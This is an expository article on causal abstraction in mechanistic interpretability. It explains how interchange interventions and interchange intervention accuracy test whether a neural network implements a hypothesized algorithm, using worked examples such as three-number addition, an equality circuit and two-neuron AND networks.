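# Causal abstraction and interchange interventions: testing whether a network implements a hypothesized model

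## Why behavior does not settle how a network computes

Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple causal model counts as a faithful simplification of a more detailed one. Researchers use it to state exactly what it means for a neural network to implement a particular algorithm. They test such a claim with interchange interventions. They run the network on two inputs, copy some internal values from one run into the other, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. This approach is part of mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies a trained network's internal parts to work out which computation it performs. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) sets out the general procedure, drawing on earlier mathematical work about describing one system at several levels of detail.

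Researchers need a test because nobody chooses the algorithm a network uses. Engineers choose the task and the training procedure, and training then adjusts the network's numerical weights until the outputs are right.

### One task, several algorithms

A network that receives three whole numbers, X, Y and Z, and always outputs their correct sum could add X and Y first and then Z, or add Y and Z first and then X. Since (X+Y)+Z equals X+(Y+Z) for all numbers, both procedures give the same output for every input, so no number of input-output examples can show which one the network uses. The procedures differ only in their intermediate values. Given 1, 3 and 5, the first computes 4 and the second computes 8 before both output 9.

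In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) trained GPT-2 small, the smallest version of an early OpenAI language model, until it perfectly summed three numbers, X, Y and Z, each between 1 and 10. They then listed ways the network might do this. It could compute X+Y first, Y+Z first or X+Z first, or add all three numbers at once. These methods all give the same sums, so the network's correct answers don't show which one it uses. No such list can be complete, because, as they note, infinitely many algorithms solve any given task, since one can always add steps that do nothing useful. A researcher therefore has to start with a specific hypothesis, usually from an analysis of the task or from theories of how people perform it.

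Marr (1982), a vision scientist, argued that understanding an information-processing device takes three levels of description, which he explained using a supermarket cash register. The computational theory covers what the device does and why. The register adds prices, and addition has certain properties whatever method is used; for example, grouping the numbers differently doesn't change the total. The level of representation and algorithm covers how the device does this, for instance with Arabic numerals and a rule for carrying digits. The hardware level covers the physical parts. A child with a pencil may follow the same algorithm as the cash register on quite different hardware, and a single computational theory can usually be carried out by several algorithms. In a neural network, the input-output function belongs to the computational level, and the weights and internal values correspond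 to the hardware. The question about X+Y and Y+Z belongs to the level of representation and algorithm.

### How far behavior can go

Behavior is still evidence about algorithms, and Marr relied on it. Different algorithms tend to fail in different ways when pushed to their limits or deprived of information. Experiments on human perception convinced Marr and his colleague Tomaso Poggio that the brain does not use their first algorithm for combining the images from the two eyes. Behavior fails to distinguish two algorithms only when they agree on everything the observer records.

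Modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, is a well-studied example. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to add numbers modulo 59. The networks typically learned to place the numbers around a circle. Some then used a "Clock" algorithm, which adds the two numbers' angles. Others used a "Pizza" algorithm, which takes the midpoint between the two points and finds the answer from the slice of the circle that contains it. With the Pizza algorithm, but not the Clock, the network's score for the correct answer drops when the two numbers lie almost opposite each other, because their midpoint is then close to the center, where the slices are hard to tell apart.

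Zhong and colleagues measured whether the score depends on the distance between the two inputs, using an index between 0 and 1 that is low when it does. The index was 0.17 for a typical Pizza network and 0.85 for a typical Clock network. The scores behind the answers are therefore a good clue to which kind of network produced them, but an observer who records only the chosen answers would miss the difference.

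Whether the two networks run different algorithms depends on the level of detail in the description. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reexamined Clock and Pizza networks and found that both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, a classical method for recovering a number from its remainders. Described this way, they run the same algorithm and differ only in how they implement it. The question of which algorithm a network runs is therefore incomplete until someone specifies which steps matter.

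*Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents two systems built from noisy units, one with feedback loops and one a simple chain. For every input, their outputs have identical probabilities at the moment of response, so no number of trials that set the input and read the output at that moment can distinguish them. Recording a single interior unit distinguishes them with odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

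He and colleagues also trained 30 recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time, to report whether the number of ones so far was odd or even. All 30 reached 100% accuracy. The smallest group of internal units that could carry the odd-or-even variable, with success defined as more than 90%, had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one. This is weaker evidence than the matched pair, because the 30 networks may all track the same variable and spread it over different numbers of units, which would be a difference in Marr's hardware rather than in the algorithm.

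Cognitive scientists face the same problem when they use large AI models as models of the mind. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) warns that a model can reproduce people's responses while using different representations or search strategies, so that a close match in behavior makes the model seem to explain more than it does.

### Causal models and interventions

To compare a hypothesis with a network, we need both in the same form, which here is a causal model. A causal model is a set of variables. Input variables are set from outside, and every other variable has a rule that computes its value from other variables. Output variables feed into no other variable, and those between the inputs and outputs are called intermediate variables. The hypothesis that the network first adds X and Y can be written as a causal model with inputs X, Y and Z, an intermediate variable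 that computes X + Y, and an output that adds Z to that sum. In the rival hypothesis, the intermediate variable computes Y + Z. A small, readable causal model that serves as a hypothesis about a network is called a high-level model.

Intervening on a variable means replacing its rule with a fixed value and leaving every other rule in place. Suppose the inputs X, Y and Z are 1, 3 and 5, and we set the intermediate variable to 9. In the model that adds X and Y first, the output becomes 9 plus 5, or 14. In the model that adds Y and Z first, it becomes 1 plus 9, or 10. Two models that give the same output for every possible input can therefore give different outputs when we intervene on an intermediate variable. The intervention also stops the variable from depending on its usual causes, so in the model that adds X and Y first, changing X no longer affects the output.

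A neural network is a very large causal model. Its variables are its activations, the numbers it computes on the way from input to output. A known formula determines each activation, typically a weighted sum of earlier activations followed by a simple fixed function. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, point out that researchers therefore already know all the low-level causal facts about a network. But researchers still lack a description that a person can follow. They also have an advantage over scientists who study brains, weather or economies, because they can measure every activation exactly and set it to any value. Current work starts by treating networks as causal models. For example, *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), a study of how the language model Llama handles cyclic concepts, represents both the network and the proposed algorithms this way.

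Setting the intermediate sum to 9 is trivial in the high-level model, but nobody knows in advance which pattern of activations in the network stands for 9, if any does. The experimenter therefore copies activations from another run in which the sum should be 9. In a worked example from the Stanford AI Lab, the network adds 1, 3 and 5 in one run and 4, 5 and 6 in another. The experimenter suspects that a certain hidden unit holds X+Y, and copies its value from the second run into the first. If the unit does hold X+Y, the output will be 4+5+5, or 14. The output would be 12 if the unit held Y+Z, and 13 if it held X+Z. If the output stayed at 9, that would suggest that the network doesn't use the unit.

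The inputs must be chosen so that the three groupings predict different outputs. Geiger and colleagues (2021) illustrate the same procedure with 1, 2, 3 and 4, 5, 6. Each number in one input differs from its counterpart in the other by 3, so all three groupings predict 12, and the result could not show which one the network uses.

### Why reading out information is not enough

A simpler way to look inside a network is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property, such as the value of X+Y, from the network's activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information about the property. But Belinkov (2021), in the standard review *Probing Classifiers*, stresses that this does not show whether the network uses that information to make its predictions. One reason it might not, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), is that activations can hold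 leftovers from earlier processing that no later step uses.

In 2021, Geiger and colleagues built a small network that adds three numbers, X, Y and Z. It has three hidden units. One computes X+Y, another copies Z, and the third computes X+Y+Z. A probe will find X+Y perfectly in the first unit and Z perfectly in the second, as one would expect if the network added X and Y first and then added Z. But the output depends only on the third unit, so setting the other two to any values would not change the answer.

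The same paper shows the gap in BERT, a language model that the team fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. One step in their high-level model computes the relation between the two sentences' object phrases, such as whether one is more general than the other. Probes found this relation at nearly every location the team examined, but swapping activations between inputs had the predicted effect at only a few of them.

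How well a probe can recover a value from a set of activations does not show whether those activations affect the network's answer. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) studied an image network that counts objects and holds a separate set of activations for each patch of the picture. In the final layers, probes recovered the count from the object patches with more than 90% accuracy, yet replacing those activations left the answer unchanged. In the middle layers the probes did poorly, but copying the activations of one object from a two-object picture into the run on a one-object picture changed the answer from 1 to 2.

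Huang and Chang tested only 20 pairs of pictures on a single network. In one test, they copied middle-layer activations from the network's run on a four-object picture into its run on a one-object picture. The answer rose to two or three but never to four, so those activations affect the count without holding an accurate copy of it. A change in the output shows that a location matters, but learning what the location contributes requires a hypothesis that predicts which output should appear.

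Probes can still be useful. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) broke activations down into separate features and intervened on the ones that a probe relied on. Many affected only the probe, but some affected both the probe and the model's behavior. The studies Belinkov reviews are also divided on how often probes find features that a model uses. A probe is a reasonable way to decide where to intervene first, and the Stanford AI Lab recommends it for that purpose. On the account of representation in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025), an internal state represents a property only if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform the task, and the state could in principle misrepresent the property.

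### Agents and world models

The gap between behavior and mechanism matters especially for agents, systems that choose actions in an environment to reach goals. An agent's policy is the rule that gives its action for each goal and each history, meaning everything that has happened so far. The policy completely describes the agent's behavior, as a table of all sums would for the adding network. A world model approximates the probability that an action taken in one state of the environment will lead to a given next state. For a robot in a corridor, it might give a step forward a 90% chance of succeeding and a 10% chance of failing because the wheels slip.

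An agent might contain a world model and consult it before acting, or it might act well through learned responses, with nothing inside that serves as a world model. Under suitable conditions, a researcher can compute a world model from the agent's policy without access to its activations. That result doesn't show whether the agent itself uses one, just as getting every sum right doesn't show whether a network ever computes X+Y.

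This raises two questions. Can we infer a model from an agent's behavior alone and use it as the hypothesis in an intervention test on the agent's activations? And if the activations match that model only partly, or not at all, what can we conclude about how the agent chooses its actions?

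## When one causal model is an abstraction of another

To test whether a network implements a high-level model, researchers need an exact definition of "implements". Much of the work behind the definition they use was done outside AI, on gases, brains, elections and the climate, which scientists also describe at more than one level of detail.

A simplified description can fail when it combines variables that have different effects. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) gives an example from the history of medicine. Researchers once treated total blood cholesterol as a cause of heart disease, but when they put patients on diets that raised or lowered it, the results conflicted. The total is the sum of LDL, which is bad for the heart, and HDL, which is good for it. If one diet raises LDL and another raises HDL by the same amount, they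 have the same effect on the total but opposite effects on the heart, so "raising total cholesterol" has no definite result. Temperature is a better summary of a gas. Many different motions of the molecules give the same temperature, but the prediction that heating the gas raises its pressure does not depend on which of them occurred.

### Exact transformation

Rubenstein and colleagues made this idea precise. Call the detailed model L, for low-level, and the simple one H, for high-level. Two translations connect them. The first, τ (tau), turns a state of L, meaning a value for every variable in L, into a state of H. The second, ω (omega), turns an intervention on L into an intervention on H. H is an exact transformation of L if the following equation holds for every intervention i in an agreed set:

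τ(Run(L after i)) = Run(H after ω(i))

"Run" stands for the values that all of a model's variables take once the intervention is in place. (The 2017 definition compares probability distributions; this is the version for models without chance.)

The equation compares two ways of working out the effect of an intervention. The first is to intervene on the detailed model, run it, and translate the outcome into high-level terms. The second is to translate the intervention first and run only the simple model. For a gas, the first means changing the motion of every molecule and then calculating the temperature and pressure, and the second means using the gas law directly. The two results must always be identical. Doing nothing normally counts as an intervention, so the models must also agree when nothing is changed.

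The definition requires every high-level intervention to have at least one low-level counterpart, since otherwise H would make predictions about manipulations that nobody could carry out on L. It also requires ω to preserve order, meaning that if one low-level intervention does everything another does and more, the same must be true of their translations. Suppose H replaces two variables with their sum, and the first variable is normally 1. Setting the second variable to 0 makes the sum 1, and setting both to 0 makes the sum 0. In L, the second intervention only adds a step to the first. If ω translates the two interventions as "set the sum to 1" and "set the sum to 0", the equation holds for both, but H wrongly implies that the second intervention has to undo the first.

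Whether one model is an abstraction of another depends on the agreed set of interventions. *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) describes a vote with 99 voters and two advertisements that a campaign may run. The high-level model replaces the individual votes with the totals for three groups of 33. This abstraction works as long as the only interventions are on the advertisements. Forcing voter 3 to vote yes has no high-level counterpart, because the total for that voter's group could still be anywhere from 1 to 33.

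Beckers and Halpern consider exact transformation too permissive. With probabilistic models, a convenient choice of distribution can hide real differences between L and H. So can a convenient choice of ω, which exact transformation lets researchers choose separately from τ. Beckers and Halpern instead calculate ω from τ. They take all the low-level states that agree with an intervention and translate each one with τ. If the result is exactly the set of high-level states in which certain variables have certain values, then setting those variables to those values is the intervention's high-level counterpart. Otherwise, the intervention has no counterpart, and their definition leaves it out.

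### Constructive abstraction

Beckers and Halpern then tighten the definition in steps, ending with constructive abstraction, which they expect to be the most useful in practice. It limits τ to translations that work by dividing the variables of L into non-overlapping groups, with one group for each variable of H and possibly a leftover group with no counterpart in H. Each group except the leftover one has a value map, which converts the values of its members into a value of the corresponding high-level variable. In the election, a group is 33 votes and its value map adds them up. Interpretability researchers call the groups and value maps together an alignment. The alignment completely determines τ and ω, which leaves only the equation to check.

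*Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) describes this notion as central, "perhaps the paradigmatic" one, and as particularly useful for AI models. Beckers and Halpern conjectured that, under a few minor technical conditions, their next-strictest notion, strong abstraction, always amounts to grouping variables, but *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) gives examples of strong abstractions that do not.

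In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues separate three ways an alignment simplifies L: it drops some variables, merges others into one, and merges values that need not be distinguished in H. Merging values is harmless when the differences between them have no further effect. A model of a bird trained to peck at anything red, for example, can merge crimson and scarlet. But suppose X is 0 or 1, Y is always X + 2, and a high-level model merges the two values of X while keeping both values of Y. Nothing in that model can determine whether Y is 2 or 3. This is the cholesterol problem again, so an arbitrary alignment need not yield an abstraction.

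### The equality circuit

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger and colleagues give an example small enough to check by hand, based on a task that psychologists use to study abstract thought in infants and animals. The subject sees two pairs of objects and judges whether both pairs show the same relation. The answer is yes if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. Humans and chimpanzees can learn this task, but pigeons have not shown that they can.

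The high-level model is a circuit with four inputs, A1 to A4, each 0 or 1. Each gate outputs 1 if its two incoming values are equal and 0 otherwise. Gate B1 compares A1 with A2, gate B2 compares A3 with A4, and gate C compares B1 with B2. On the input (1, 0, 1, 1), B1 is 0, B2 is 1, and C is 0. Intervening to set B1 to 1 changes C to 1.

The low-level model is a neural network with inputs X1 to X4, two hidden layers of four units each, and an output Y. It uses the function ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0. Calling the first hidden layer U and the second V, the rules are:

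- U1 = ReLU(X1 − X2) and U2 = ReLU(X2 − X1)
- U3 = ReLU(X3 − X4) and U4 = ReLU(X4 − X3)
- V1 = ReLU(U1 + U2 − U3 − U4) and V2 = ReLU(U3 + U4 − U1 − U2)
- V3 = ReLU(U1 + U2) and V4 = ReLU(U3 + U4)
- Y = ReLU(V1 + V2 − 0.99 V3 − 0.99 V4)

Nothing here looks like an equality gate. But U1 + U2 is the distance between X1 and X2, which is 0 if the first pair matches and 1 if it doesn't. Call this a, and call the corresponding sum for the second pair b. V1 + V2 is then the distance between a and b, so the whole network computes Y = ReLU(|a − b| − 0.99(a + b)). An output of 0 means yes and a positive output means no. There are sixteen possible inputs but only four combinations of a and b, and one input of each kind is enough to check them all:

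| Input | U1 to U4 | V1 to V4 | Y | Network's answer | Circuit's C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 (yes) | 1 |
| 1, 0, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.01 | 0 (no) | 0 |
| 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.01 | 0 (no) | 0 |
| 1, 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 1 (yes) | 1 |

The last two output weights must be negative. Some copies of the paper show them as 0.99 without the minus sign, but then the input in the bottom row would give Y = 1.98, which means no, when the correct answer is yes. Their absolute value must also be slightly less than 1, because at exactly −1, Y would be 0 for every input.

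This only shows that the network and the circuit behave alike. To show that the circuit is a constructive abstraction of the network, we need an alignment. Each A corresponds to the X with the same number. B1 corresponds to the pair U1 and U2, and is 1 if they are equal and 0 if they differ. B2 corresponds to U3 and U4 in the same way. C corresponds to Y, and is 1 if Y is 0 or less. The V units have no counterpart in the circuit.

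On the earlier input (1, 0, 1, 1), setting U1 and U2 to 0 makes all four V units 0, so Y is also 0, which translates to C = 1. Translating the intervention first gives "set B1 to 1", and the circuit then also gives C = 1. On the input (1, 0, 0, 1), setting U3 and U4 to 0 translates to "set B2 to 1". The network's output rises from 0 to 0.01, which means no, and the circuit's C falls from 1 to 0. The same four combinations of a and b cover every other intervention of this kind, because Y depends on the U units only through a and b.

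The abstraction holds only if the value map is limited to the pairs of U1 and U2 values that real inputs produce, which are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). No input makes both equal to 1, but an experimenter could set them that way. Under the value map, they would count as equal, so B1 would be 1, while for the rest of the network a would be 2. If the second pair matches, Y is then 0.02, or no, but the circuit predicts yes. Beckers and Halpern require a value map to cover all possible settings, so the example would fail their version with this map. Geiger and colleagues allow partial maps, which fits how researchers test networks, since interchange interventions use only values taken from real runs.

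*Causal Abstraction* describes a larger network for the same task, with three shapes in place of 0 and 1. Geiger and colleagues checked the equation for this network by computer on all 81 inputs, on the 6,561 ways to combine an input with values from one other run, and on the 531,441 ways to combine it with values from two others. It held in every case.

### When neurons serve several variables

Each U unit in the hand-built network serves only one gate, but training rarely produces this arrangement. In a trained network, a single neuron typically carries part of several quantities, and each quantity is spread over many neurons. Constructive abstraction cannot describe such a network directly, because it does not allow groups of neurons to overlap.

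*Causal Abstraction* gives a small example of the problem. A network takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should output 1 only if both are 1. Its two neurons represent the inputs as a point in the plane, with the axes rotated by 20 degrees. The inputs (1, 0) set the neurons to about (0.94, −0.34), (0, 1) sets them to (0.34, 0.94), and (1, 1) sets them to (1.28, 0.60). The output rule reverses the rotation, adds the two recovered values and checks whether the sum is 2.

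Suppose a researcher guesses that the first neuron holds the first input. The researcher runs the network on (0, 1) but replaces the first neuron's value with its value from a run on (1, 0). If the guess were right, the network would output 1, as it does when both inputs are 1. But both neurons are now at 0.94, the recovered sum is about 1.77, and the network still outputs 0. Putting both neurons in one group doesn't help either, because the researcher could then no longer change one input's value without changing the other.

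The solution is to rotate the axes back before forming any groups. The new coordinates are then the first and second inputs. Changing the first from 0 to 1 and converting back puts the neurons at (1.28, 0.60), and the output is 1, the correct value. An invertible function that re-describes activations in this way is an alignment map. Because it is invertible, no information is lost, and the re-described network is the same causal system in different terms. H is an abstraction-under-translation of L if some alignment map turns L into a model of which H is a constructive abstraction. Geiger and colleagues report that rotating the coordinates of a hidden layer revealed the circuit in a network trained on the equality task, while no grouping of whole neurons did.

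Setting one of the new coordinates changes both neurons, by amounts that depend on what their values would otherwise have been. In the theory, this operation is an interventional, which replaces the rules of some variables with new rules that may depend on the old ones. An ordinary intervention, such as setting a neuron to a fixed value, is the special case in which each new rule is a constant.

Interventionals can change a model in almost any way, so the theory allows only families of them that behave like ordinary interventions. Setting two different variables must give the same result in either order, and setting the same variable twice must have the same effect as the second setting alone. A family with these properties is called an intervention algebra. Operations that set one digit of a whole number qualify. Setting the tens digit of 472 to 0 changes only that digit, giving 402, so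 the digits act as separate variables even though they are stored in a single number. Flipping a value does not qualify, because doing it twice restores the original value instead of having the same effect as flipping once.

### Approximate abstraction

The equation in the definition must hold exactly, and for most real systems it fails somewhere. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) discusses a model of the Pacific climate that reduces measurements from a grid of locations to one wind variable and one sea-temperature variable. One value of the temperature variable corresponds to El Niño. The model is informative, but its predictions are only approximate, like those of the ideal gas law.

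Geiger and colleagues measure how close an approximation is by using a similarity measure to compare the two high-level states that the equation would require to be identical. They weight the interventions with a probability distribution and combine the comparisons into one number with a summary statistic, such as the average. For neural networks, the usual score of this type is the share of interchange interventions after which the output matches the prediction.

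Each ingredient can change the result. For example, a detailed model might add any two whole numbers while a coarse one adds only multiples of ten, with a translation that rounds down to the nearest ten. For 14 + 23, adding and then rounding gives 30, and so does rounding and then adding. For 17 + 25, the detailed model gives 42, which rounds down to 40, while the coarse model adds 10 and 20 and gets 30. The models differ by 10 whenever the last digits add up to 10 or more, as they do for 45 of the 100 possible pairs of digits. The average error is 4.5, the figure that Geiger and colleagues calculate. The worst error, which Beckers and colleagues measure, is 10, and the two models agree exactly 55% of the time. If the test used only numbers ending in 0 to 4, it would find no errors.

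A model that fits less closely may still be the better explanation. Suppose a network follows the equality circuit except that it treats one mismatched pair as matching, and so gives wrong answers. A second circuit with this exception written into its gate fits the network exactly, so strictly speaking the network implements the second circuit. But we would naturally explain the wrong answers by saying that the network misclassifies that pair, which makes sense only if the first circuit is the standard. Geiger and colleagues suggest that the first circuit may explain more because it is simpler, or because the larger system around the network treats the wrong answers as errors to correct.

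### Implementation as abstraction

Philosophers have long asked what it takes for a physical system to carry out a computation. Early accounts required only a mapping from physical states to computational states under which each step of the system matched a step of the computation. Putnam and Searle objected that such mappings are so easy to find that the accounts are trivial. Chalmers replied with a stricter account, in which a system must have separate parts whose causal relations mirror those of the computation.

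Geiger and colleagues use causal abstraction to specify this mirroring. In their view, a system implements a computation only if the computation, written as a causal model, is an abstraction-under-translation of the system. They first present this as a necessary condition, which allows for the view that a computation must also involve representations. Later they say they are inclined to accept it as a full, if minimal, account of implementation.

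How much this account rules out depends on which alignment maps it allows. Consider a circuit that solves the equality task with two intermediate variables, D1 and D2. D1 records whether the first pair matches, but nothing uses it. D2 computes the final answer from all four inputs in a single step, and the output copies D2. Although this circuit doesn't seem to compare the two pairs' relations, we can re-describe D1 and D2 as D1 and a new variable that is 1 when D1 and D2 are equal. The new variable is 1 exactly when the second pair matches, so the re-described circuit is the original equality circuit, with its gates B1, B2 and C.

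This re-description requires a complicated set of interventionals. Setting B1 to 0 means fixing D1 at 0 and giving D2 a new rule that outputs 1 exactly when A3 and A4 differ. The re-description is ruled out if only rotations or other linear maps are allowed, but it is permitted if any invertible map is allowed. In that case, under mild assumptions, every network that solves a task implements every algorithm for it.

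Geiger and colleagues accept that the odd circuit implements the equality circuit in their minimal sense. The operations on D1 and D2 give an experimenter full control and produce the results that the equality circuit predicts. They think something still seems wrong because we are also asking whether the description is a good explanation, which is a separate question. If a child learns a task with faces by comparing two relations, the child should also be able to do it with arrows, because only the first step, recognizing the new objects, has to change. A description gives little reason to expect this transfer if it depends on a mapping that doesn't match how the system works.

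## Swapping activations between inputs and scoring the result

The definition of abstraction covers every intervention that has a high-level counterpart. An experimenter can set an activation in a trained network to any number, but the high-level counterparts of most of those numbers aren't known in advance. Interchange interventions avoid this problem by using only values whose high-level counterpart is already known.

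### The procedure

The test needs a high-level model, one of its intermediate variables (call it V), and the activations that the alignment assigns to V (call them A). One trial has six steps:

1. Choose two inputs, the base and the source.
2. Run the network on the source and record the values of A.
3. Run the network on the base, but when it reaches A, replace the values there with the recorded ones.
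4. Let the run finish without further changes and read the output.
5. Make the same swap in the high-level model: compute V for the source, set V to that value while the model processes the base, and read the output.
6. Count the trial as a success if the two outputs match.

Interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, is the share of trials that succeed. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, define it with a formula. Let N(b, A←s) be the network's output on base b when A has its values from source s, let H(b, V←s) be the high-level model's output after the matching swap, and let n be the number of possible inputs. Then

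IIA = (1/n²) × Σ [N(b, A←s) = H(b, V←s)]

The sum runs over all n² ordered pairs of inputs, and the bracket is 1 if the two outputs are equal and 0 otherwise. If IIA is 1 over all pairs, the high-level model, reduced to its inputs, its output and V, is a constructive abstraction of the network. To test several intermediate variables together, the experimenter takes each one from its own source in the same trial. With k sources, the average covers n^(k+1) combinations.

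Ordinary accuracy is a special case of IIA. If the base and source are always the same input, the swap changes nothing, and IIA is the share of inputs on which the network and the high-level model agree, as Geiger and colleagues note in *Causal Abstraction*. A network that gets every input right can therefore fail the test only on pairs of different inputs.

### Why the values come from real runs

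The swap relies on a stipulation that the values A takes on a source input represent the value V has on that input. Geiger and colleagues build the whole value map this way and leave it undefined for activations that no input produces.

The stipulation can lead to a contradiction that rules out an alignment. Suppose a researcher aligns X+Y with a unit that actually holds Z. The inputs (1, 3, 5) and (4, 5, 5) both set the unit to 5, but X+Y is 4 for the first and 9 for the second. No value map can assign both 4 and 9 to the same activation, so the alignment fails.

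The swapped values come from a real run, but there may be no input that produces the network's full state after the swap, because that state combines values from two different runs. This lets the test distinguish networks that behave identically on every real input.

### How the method arose

The name "interchange intervention" comes from Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020). In *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment and Negation*, they fine-tuned the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs in a single word. "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" entails the same sentence with "car", because every taxi is a car. Putting "not" in both sentences reverses the direction of entailment. People who are not playing any instruments are not playing sitars, but people who are not playing sitars may be playing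 other instruments.

The hypothesized algorithm finds the relation between the two words, stores it in a variable, and reverses it if "not" is present. If BERT stores the relation at some location, replacing the activation there with the one from another example should flip BERT's answer when the two examples' relations differ and leave it unchanged when they match.

The team used trial swaps to choose the most promising of 36 locations, then ran about 7 million swaps there, one for every ordered pair of examples. The algorithm did not fit the whole dataset, but a search found four groups of examples, with 98, 63, 47 and 37 members, within which every swap had the predicted result. The largest group is less than 4% of the data. If swaps had random effects, the expected number of such groups with more than 20 members would be less than one hundred-millionth.

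Besides random effects, another possible explanation is that the swap has no effect, which would give the predicted result for every pair of examples with the same relation. The finding therefore also depends on the observation that each group contained many pairs for which the swap changed BERT's answer.

Geiger, Richardson and Potts described their method as not yet formally grounded. The following year, *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* connected the method to constructive abstraction and divided it into three stages: formulating a causal model, searching for an alignment, and verifying the alignment with swaps. In that paper's experiment on more complex sentences, Geiger and colleagues still scored an alignment by the largest group of examples on which it held perfectly. IIA later replaced this score with an average, which is easier to compute but no longer identifies a set of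 inputs on which the abstraction is exact.

### A network with two neurons

A network small enough to check by hand shows how to read an IIA score. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, use a variant of the earlier network with rotated axes. It computes AND, which is true only if both inputs are 1. With inputs x1 and x2 and hidden neurons h1 and h2, its rules are:

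- h1 = 0.94x1 − 0.34x2
- h2 = 0.34x1 + 0.94x2
- The output is true if h1 + h2 is greater than 1.8.

The sum h1 + h2 is 0 for the input (0, 0), 0.60 for (0, 1), 1.28 for (1, 0) and 1.88 for (1, 1), so the network is right on all four inputs. The high-level model has two intermediate variables, one copying the first input and one copying the second, and it outputs true if both are 1.

Suppose a researcher aligns the first variable with h1 and uses (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source. In the high-level model, the swap changes the first variable from 0 to 1, and the second is already 1, so the output should be true. In the network, h1 takes its source value, 0.60, while h2 keeps its base value, 0.94. The sum is 1.54, and the network outputs false.

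With four inputs there are sixteen ordered pairs. This table gives the sum h1 + h2 after each swap:

| Base | Source (0, 0) | Source (0, 1) | Source (1, 0) | Source (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.00 | −0.34 | 0.94 | 0.60 |
| (0, 1) | 0.94 | 0.60 | 1.88 | 1.54 |
| (1, 0) | 0.34 | 0.00 | 1.28 | 0.94 |
| (1, 1) | 1.28 | 0.94 | 2.22 | 1.88 |

The high-level model predicts "true" when the source's first input and the base's second input are both 1. Four pairs meet this condition, with sums of 1.88, 1.54, 2.22 and 1.88. Only 1.54 is below 1.8. The other twelve sums are 1.28 or less, so the network correctly outputs false. IIA is therefore 15/16, or about 94%.

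The example also shows that setting an activation to a value no input produces can be misleading. To illustrate ordinary interventions, Geiger and colleagues set h1 to 1.34 on the input (0, 1), which makes the sum 2.28 and the output true. We would expect that output if h1 held the first input and 1.34 meant "1". But real inputs set h1 only to −0.34, 0, 0.60 or 0.94, so nothing supports that reading of 1.34, and the result is little evidence of how the network works.

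### What to compare the score with

The 94% score should be compared with a baseline of 75%, which is what a location that the network ignores would score. Swaps there would never change the output, so the prediction would be right for the 12 of 16 pairs where the high-level model expects no change and wrong for the other four. h1 gets three of those four right as well.

The same correction matters more for another AND network, which Geiger and colleagues used in 2021 to show that a network can behave perfectly and still have imperfect IIA. It scored 81.25%, matching on 26 of the 32 swaps for its two variables. Swaps with no effect would have matched on 24, so the alignment beat the baseline by only two. One training step on a failed swap then raised the score to 100% without changing the network's answers on real inputs. Geiger and colleagues developed this technique, interchange intervention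 training, to give networks a chosen causal structure.

Geiger and colleagues called pairs for which the output should change "impactful" and required at least one in each group they counted, to make sure that the network was using the variable. But scoring only impactful pairs would also mislead. If we align the second variable of the two-neuron network with h2, IIA is again 15/16, but now all four impactful pairs succeed. The one failure has base (1, 1) and source (0, 1). Both have 1 as their second input, so the swap should leave the output true, but it becomes false.

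This is the same hybrid state as before, with h1 at 0.60 and h2 at 0.94. It appears as a missing change when we test h1 and as an unexpected change when we test h2. Reporting the two kinds of pairs separately would reveal both problems.

The score can depend heavily on the mix of pairs. When the base's second input is 0, the high-level model always predicts false, so even swapping activations at a location that has no effect on the output succeeds on all eight pairs. A sample with many such pairs would make any alignment look good. Geiger and colleagues also used only examples that the network answered correctly, since otherwise its ordinary mistakes would count against the alignment. This is reasonable, but it limits the conclusion to those examples.

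The score depends on the coordinates too. As in the earlier network, rotating the axes back by 20 degrees recovers the two inputs:

- y1 = 0.94h1 + 0.34h2, which equals x1
- y2 = −0.34h1 + 0.94h2, which equals x2

If we swap y1 instead of h1 and then convert back to h1 and h2, the network ends up in the same state as if its first input had come from the source and its second from the base. It gives the correct output for all four such states, so IIA is 16/16. The earlier failure was therefore evidence against the choice of h1, not against the high-level model. We can read the right rotation from the weights here, but in a large network researchers have to learn it.

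However, a network can get a perfect score without cleanly separating the variables. If the threshold were 1.4 instead of 1.8, the network would still compute AND, and swapping h1 itself would succeed on all sixteen pairs because 1.54 would now exceed the threshold. But h1 would mix the two inputs exactly as before. IIA only measures differences that change the output, and at this lower threshold the mixing would never change it.

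### Sampling error

Testing every pair of inputs is rarely possible, since ten thousand inputs make 100 million ordered pairs. Researchers usually test a random sample, so the score is an estimate, and they often report it without a margin of error. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) provides one for IIA and similar scores.

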